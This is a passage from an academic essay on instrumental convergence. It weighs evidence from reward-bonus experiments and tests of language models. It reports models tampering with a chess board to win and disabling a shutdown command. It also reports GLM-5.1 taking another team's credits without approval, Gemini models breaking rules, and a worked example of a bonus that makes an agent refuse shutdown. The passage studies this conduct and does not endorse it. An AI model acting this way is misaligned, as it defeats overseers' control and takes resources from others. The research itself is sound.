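Designers can reduce the ambiguity by letting the agent keep learning after the change and by running a control. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing a machine with an otherwise identical copy that lacks the history in question. If the study measures learning itself, they say, the copy must also share the training procedure's running statistics and stored experience. In the key room, the copy would be a learner that never received the bonus. If the copy takes 140 attempts to abandon the key, the experimenter can attribute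 that much of the other agent's persistence to slow learning.

Inspecting an agent's estimates can help identify its goal, but different parts of the agent may point to different goals. In CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues found that the component that estimates value gave its highest values beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Someone reading those estimates would have concluded that the agent wanted to be at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases and kept going right.

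The test is hardest to run on survival and resources, the means that concerned Omohundro and Bostrom most. An experimenter can unlock a box, but can't easily construct a situation in which survival or resources no longer help an agent do anything it wants. One option is to give an agent a task with a definite end, let it finish, and see whether it still resists being switched off. But an agent that is unsure whether it has finished still has an instrumental reason to stay on, like Bostrom's agent that keeps counting its 32 paperclips.

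## What evidence about one can show about the other

Researchers have tested reward bonuses for curiosity, competence and control in dozens of environments. It is harder to test an agent's reasons for wanting survival or resources, and the bonus results could replace some of those tests if they are also evidence about capable planners. Whether they are evidence depends on which half of Bostrom's thesis is in question.

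### Useful to have, costly to get

Bostrom argues from a claim about what would help many agents (the usefulness claim) to a claim about what many agents are likely to pursue (the pursuit claim). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, treat these as separate claims.

An agent may not pursue something useful, because it isn't worth the effort or because getting it conflicts with something else the agent wants. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the money is not worth the time and the attempt might fail. Thorstad could use more money, but would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

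The key room can show the same gap. Suppose the room also has an unlocked box that gives a reward of 0.95. The locked box still gives 1, the key is still one step away, and the discount is 0.9. An agent that starts with the key opens the locked box and gets 1. An agent without the key would get only 0.9 by fetching it first, so it opens the unlocked box for 0.95. The key is worth 0.05 to any agent that has it, but no planner in this room would fetch it. A learner would fetch it if the bonus for getting the key were above 0.05.

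Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at so little cost that it would pursue them anyway. Gallow, who calls the superintelligent agent Sia, answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so an assumption about Sia's costs is an assumption about Sia's desires, and Bostrom himself thinks intelligence tells us little about those. This is convincing for costs like Thorstad's scruples about robbery. It is less convincing for time, since an agent that can earn a fortune in an hour gives up less than one that needs thirty years, whatever either would have done instead.

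Thorstad also points out that the pursuit claim leaves open how far agents will go. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks and almost nobody seeks control of the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. An argument that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe therefore needs a stronger claim about how far agents will go. Bonus experiments cannot establish that claim, because the designer decides how large the bonus is.

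### Agents with random goals

Gallow examined the pursuit claim by supposing that Sia's desires are a random draw from all possible desires and asking what instrumental rationality alone would lead Sia to choose. In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each action. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

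Gallow found three biases in Sia, an agent with random desires. Sia is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that lead to more choices later. But random desires did not make Sia more likely than not to promote its own survival, improve its mind, develop technology or acquire resources.

Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Experiments with reward bonuses can't help settle this dispute, because no common bonus rewards an agent for keeping its goals.

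Thorstad objects to Turner and colleagues' theorem, which counts how many ways of shuffling an agent's rewards favour keeping options open. An agent maximises the rewards it actually has, so facts about shuffled versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those instead. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of shuffled values that favour a crime, but it hardly makes Thorstad more likely to have acquired such values. Likewise, training might make some rewards far more likely than others.

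Thorstad's other example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and designers could use it to make agents safe. One can object that a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also weakens the argument that they will avoid shutdown, since that argument relies on counting states too.

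### A defence of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the case for convergence was incomplete but thinks that part of it is true. His agents maximise expected utility, and a random process sets their goals. He assumes only that the process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities, and almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes. He describes a situation by its lotteries, which are all the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about from there.

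Suppose one situation offers every lottery that another offers, and some more. Tarsney proved that a random agent is then more likely, but not certain, to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, almost every agent will choose it, and will accept at least some small sacrifice or risk to get it.

For example, suppose an agent can reach any of four places from one position, but only two of those four from another. Half of all agents with random preferences have their favourite place among the two, so they gain nothing from the larger choice and would take no risk for it. The others would take some risk. If one of them values its favourite place at 0.9 and the better of the two at 0.6, it would accept up to a one-in-three risk of ending up with nothing, since two thirds of 0.9 is 0.6.

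Tarsney's results cover some of Bostrom's categories of instrumental goals, under idealised assumptions. A dead agent has only one lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) left, and a living agent can usually get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney considers the case for resources more tenuous, because it assumes that money or energy helps with every possible end.

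This answers part of Gallow's objection about what agents must give up for power. Agents will give up something, although the proof does not show how much. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no ranking of all situations by power can predict random agents' choices. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

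| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Both kinds of agent are rational, but they seek different kinds of power. Predicting which option more agents will choose requires knowing something about how they got their goals.

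The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost every such agent would be tempted to try, unless the attempt would require giving up a lot or the agent can already expect something very good. If future AI agents live in a world with many competing powers, as people do now, Tarsney thinks the convergence of their goals may do relatively little to help us predict what they will do.

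### What the success of a bonus adds

Bonus experiments can supply some of the information missing from Tarsney's random agents. The tasks people set for their agents are a sample of the goals artificial agents will have, at least if training works. If a bonus for information helps learners across many of these tasks, that is evidence for the usefulness claim over a more realistic range of goals than all conceivable ones. This connection is a reconstruction.

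"Helping" also needs a definition. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and considers accounts based on probability and on fit. Bonus experiments have a definite measure, usually the task reward that a learner collects after a fixed amount of training. But this measures how much the bonus helps a learner, not how much the rewarded thing would raise a planner's chances of reaching its goal.

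An invented example shows how much one successful experiment should change someone's mind. Suppose you think it is equally likely that information helps with most tasks and that it does not. If it does, a curiosity bonus has a 0.9 chance of improving results in a new experiment. If it doesn't, the chance is still 0.6, because a bonus may help just by keeping a stuck learner moving. After one success, the probability that information helps with most tasks is

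0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

Each independent success multiplies the odds that information is generally useful by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so five successes turn even odds into about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. A failure has a chance of 0.1 if information is generally useful and 0.4 if it is not, so one failure divides the odds by four and lowers the probability from 88% to 65%.

The effect on the pursuit claim is smaller. Suppose you think that, if information is useful, capable planners are as likely as not to give up what is needed to get it. A bonus given to a weak learner is equally likely to succeed in both cases, so its success is not evidence for either possibility.

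| Possibility | At the start | After one success | After five independent successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not useful for most tasks | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Useful, and planners will pursue it | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Useful, but planners will not pursue it | 25% | 30% | 44% |

The probability of pursuit rises from 25% to 44%, because planners are unlikely to pursue something useless. But no number of successful bonuses can raise it above 50%. That would require evidence about what pursuit requires of the agents and about their other goals.

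### Why designers keep choosing the same bonuses

Engineers in many laboratories have chosen to reward curiosity, competence and control, but their choices may not be independent evidence that these things are useful, because they drew on the same examples, animals and people. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, observe that animal behaviour inspired many exploration rewards, and that designers often rely on an intuitive understanding of how animals and people behave. If natural selection made animals curious because curiosity helped them survive, that is real evidence that curiosity is useful in animals' lives, but the evidence doesn't become stronger when many engineers copy the idea from psychology.

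Researchers have also used the same tests. They tuned many exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, where bonuses help far more than in most Atari games. In the invented example, suppose the second to fifth experiments reuse the tasks of the first. Once the first has succeeded, each repeat succeeds with probability 0.99 if information is generally useful and 0.96 if it is not. Five successes then raise the probability that information is generally useful to 63%, compared with 60% after one.

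Unpublished failures make the published successes even weaker evidence. If each group tries three independent versions of its bonus and reports only whether any of them worked, it has a 99.9% chance of reporting success if information is generally useful and a 93.6% chance otherwise. One such report raises a 50% probability that information is generally useful to 52%, and five independent reports raise it to only 58%. Trying many versions is normal in at least one kind of reward design. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average reward function written by a language model fails, so designers need many runs to find a good one.

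Since the benefit of a bonus can disappear when an agent plans well, a long record of success with weak learners may be due to something the learners lacked. A sceptic could account for this by raising the 0.6 to 0.85, in which case five independent successes would raise a 50% probability to only 57%.

### Reward functions found by search

Psychology would have less influence on the result if a search procedure chose the reward without being told to look for curiosity. Singh and colleagues ran such a search, which found a reward for opened boxes, but it could choose only from a list of rewards the experimenters had prepared.

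Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched more freely by using genetic programming, which generates small programs, keeps the ones that do best and varies them. Each program was a reward function for the grid in which an agent must drink before it can eat. When the programs could depend only on hunger and thirst, the best one achieved higher fitness than the best reward in Singh and colleagues' list. When they could also depend on the agent's position, the search was slower for about ten generations and then did slightly better. Adding up to four variables of pure noise slowed the search only a little, because the evolved programs soon ignored them.

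Zheng and colleagues replaced the programs with a neural network that reads everything that has happened in an agent's life and outputs a reward at each step. The agent learns only from this reward. The experimenters adjust the network so that agents collect more task reward over their lifetimes, and each new life starts with an untrained agent.

In one environment, a set of empty rooms contained an invisible goal whose location was fixed for a life of 200 attempts but differed between lives. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. Two hand-made bonuses, one for rarely visited states and one for prediction error, still encouraged exploration after the agent had found the goal. The learned reward encouraged exploration only while new places might contain something valuable, although nobody had designed it to do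 so.

Another environment contained three objects whose rewards were fixed for an agent's lifetime but unknown at the start. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with every value in each range equally likely. The learned reward led agents to try A and C and then keep choosing the better one, and it penalized choosing B. B's value is as uncertain as C's, but B can never be better than C, so learning its value would not change any decision. Once an agent has tried A and C, choosing the better one is worth about 0.40 per attempt on average, compared with 0.25 for always choosing C.

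These results are better evidence for the usefulness claim than another hand-made bonus would be, because the search could have produced a reward that didn't encourage curiosity. They are also evidence about which kinds of curiosity are useful. However, Zheng and colleagues designed the environments so that exploring would help the agent, and the learned reward did much worse when the network wasn't given the agent's history.

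Some of what the search found applied to more than one kind of learner. The reward still helped agents whose controls were reversed or that could also move diagonally, and it helped a Q-learning agent even though the reward network was trained with a different algorithm. A reward fitted to one agent's particular faults would be less likely to transfer. But all these agents began with no knowledge, so the experiments do not show what a capable planner would do.

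Recent searches cover more tasks. According to *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), one project used a population of agents in many environments to discover a rule that beat existing rules on Atari and also beat several algorithms on benchmarks the search had not used. The paper's own search is narrower. It adjusts twelve numbers in a reward modelled on bodily needs, so the designers decide in advance what form the needs take.

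Other researchers have language models write reward functions and improve them by evolutionary search. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* reports that in one such project the resulting rewards beat expert-written ones on most tasks. But language models learn from text in which engineers and psychologists discuss what to reward, so a curiosity bonus that such a model proposed would be weaker evidence than the reward that appeared in Zheng and colleagues' empty rooms.

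### What convergence predicts about bonuses

Evidence about planners can also support conclusions about bonuses. If a means serves most goals in a class of environments, a bonus for it should help on tasks other than those used to design it. A reward for learning a maze's layout should still work in the next maze, where a reward for approaching the first maze's exit should be useless.

The prediction must also account for the learner, since a bonus should transfer only where its target is useful and the learner would otherwise neglect it. The convergence thesis covers only usefulness. Exploration bonuses brought little overall benefit across Atari games, even though new information is presumably useful in most of them. The agents could often explore well enough without extra reward.

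Tarsney's distinction between easy and hard goals suggests a second prediction, which he does not make and nobody seems to have tested. In tasks where most outcomes are acceptable and a few are disastrous, a bonus for reliable control should transfer well. In tasks with one rare rewarded outcome, a bonus for having many different outcomes within reach should do better, even if the agent reaches them unreliably, so no single control bonus should be best for both kinds of task.

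Convergence arguments also predict side effects of shaping terms. Suppose an agent's task reward is 1 for shutting down when its work is finished, which gives it no reason to stay on. The designer then adds a control bonus of 0.01 per step for each bit of empowerment. If the agent has 2 bits while running and the discount is 0.99, staying on forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. This is more than the 1 for shutting down, so an agent that maximises its reward will not shut down.

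A bonus for staying on gives the agent a final goal that never ends, and by Omohundro's argument the agent then also has instrumental reasons to secure energy and prevent interference. A designer who rewards one convergent means may therefore get the others as well. The bonus can do harm even if capable agents would seek control anyway, because its size determines how much of the task the agent will give up for it.

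Designers already guard against simpler side effects. *CDE* (2025) describes a curiosity bonus for training language models, which rewards a model for answers it finds surprising. This might lead the model to write strange but wrong answers, so the method caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward.

### Instrumental behaviour in language models

Experiments on the pursuit claim need an agent that can plan, and until recently most such agents operated in grid worlds. Language models can make plans in ordinary situations, and researchers have begun to test whether they seek the means on Bostrom's list. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of this research, describes one test in which models tampered with a chess board to beat a strong opponent, and another in which they sometimes disabled a shutdown command.

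In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six groups, including avoiding shutdown, making copies, and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judges the responses.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used InstrumentalEval to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think through 16 stages of its training. The model trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer to, for example, a mathematics problem is right. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as instrumental behaviour.

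| Stage of training | Share of responses counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end of training. If reinforcement learning made models better planners and better planners always pursued convergent means, the rate should have risen. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a checker for mathematics or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself.

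The figures depend heavily on the judge, however. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same responses. It agreed with GPT-4o on 75.0% of them at the first stage and 88.2% at the last, exactly the shares that GPT-4o had counted as not instrumental. The average gap between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score at both stages. Both results would follow if Gemini had given every response zero, so the rise and fall may appear only in GPT-4o's scores.

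The prompts are another difficulty. One asks the model how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that offers such steps is partly following the prompt. The model is also only describing a plan, not carrying it out.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven jobs in simulated computer systems. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the model had to prevent a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. It could reduce the service's costs and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut. Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

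The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rate depended on the conditions, with 210 runs in each:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden but useful | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

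When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made the shortcut useless, models almost stopped using it, as one would expect of a means to an end. In 74 of the 83 cases where the run records supported the label, the model had tried the official procedure first.

The experiment also shows that a shortcut can be useful to a model without the model taking it. When the official procedure could not cover the budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, though the shortcut was equally useful to both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which a model took one. These differences do not seem to be a simple effect of ability. Models may have behaved better because they suspected a test, but only 11 runs contain a clear statement of that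 suspicion.

Bostrom's thesis is about agents with different final goals, but every model here had the goal of finishing its assigned job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such behaviour does not by itself confirm the thesis. Some of the shortcuts are also ordinary rule-breaking, which is not among the subgoals Bostrom listed.

### Planning or training

A model that takes a shortcut may have worked out that it needs to, or training may have rewarded it for similar behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a model that tries another route when the first one fails will finish more tasks and earn more reward, so it could learn to do this as a general habit. This habit would also produce most of the results in *Instrumental Choices*, since a blocked procedure would trigger it and a useless shortcut would have earned nothing in training.

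Language models also learn from human writing in which people collect money, avoid death and keep secrets, so a model may describe these things because they usually come next in such stories.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a situation much like the key room. The model saw a complete map of a grid and had to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

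The agent collects the key automatically when it enters that square, so some of these pick-ups may have happened on the way to the goal. A third grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, gives clearer evidence. A model with no bias toward keys should take each route about half the time, but this one picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key, 71.4% of the time against 75.5%.

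The result bears on Thorstad's doubt that a system trained on most of human knowledge would collect useless keys, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did. He argues that any current language model can explain why this would be a mistake. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it hoard keys, its reply rejected the idea and explained that the points came from chests. GPT-OSS-20B could presumably give the same explanation, yet a useless key still drew it off course. Its mistakes were small, and it nearly always reached the goal in the simpler grid, so its behavior is far from the failures that would lead to catastrophe.

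Arghal and colleagues gave the model no reward for keys, and its plan did not require a key. The most likely explanation is that it had learned from text or earlier training that keys are worth having. In the grid with the locked door, the same preference for keys would have looked like good planning.
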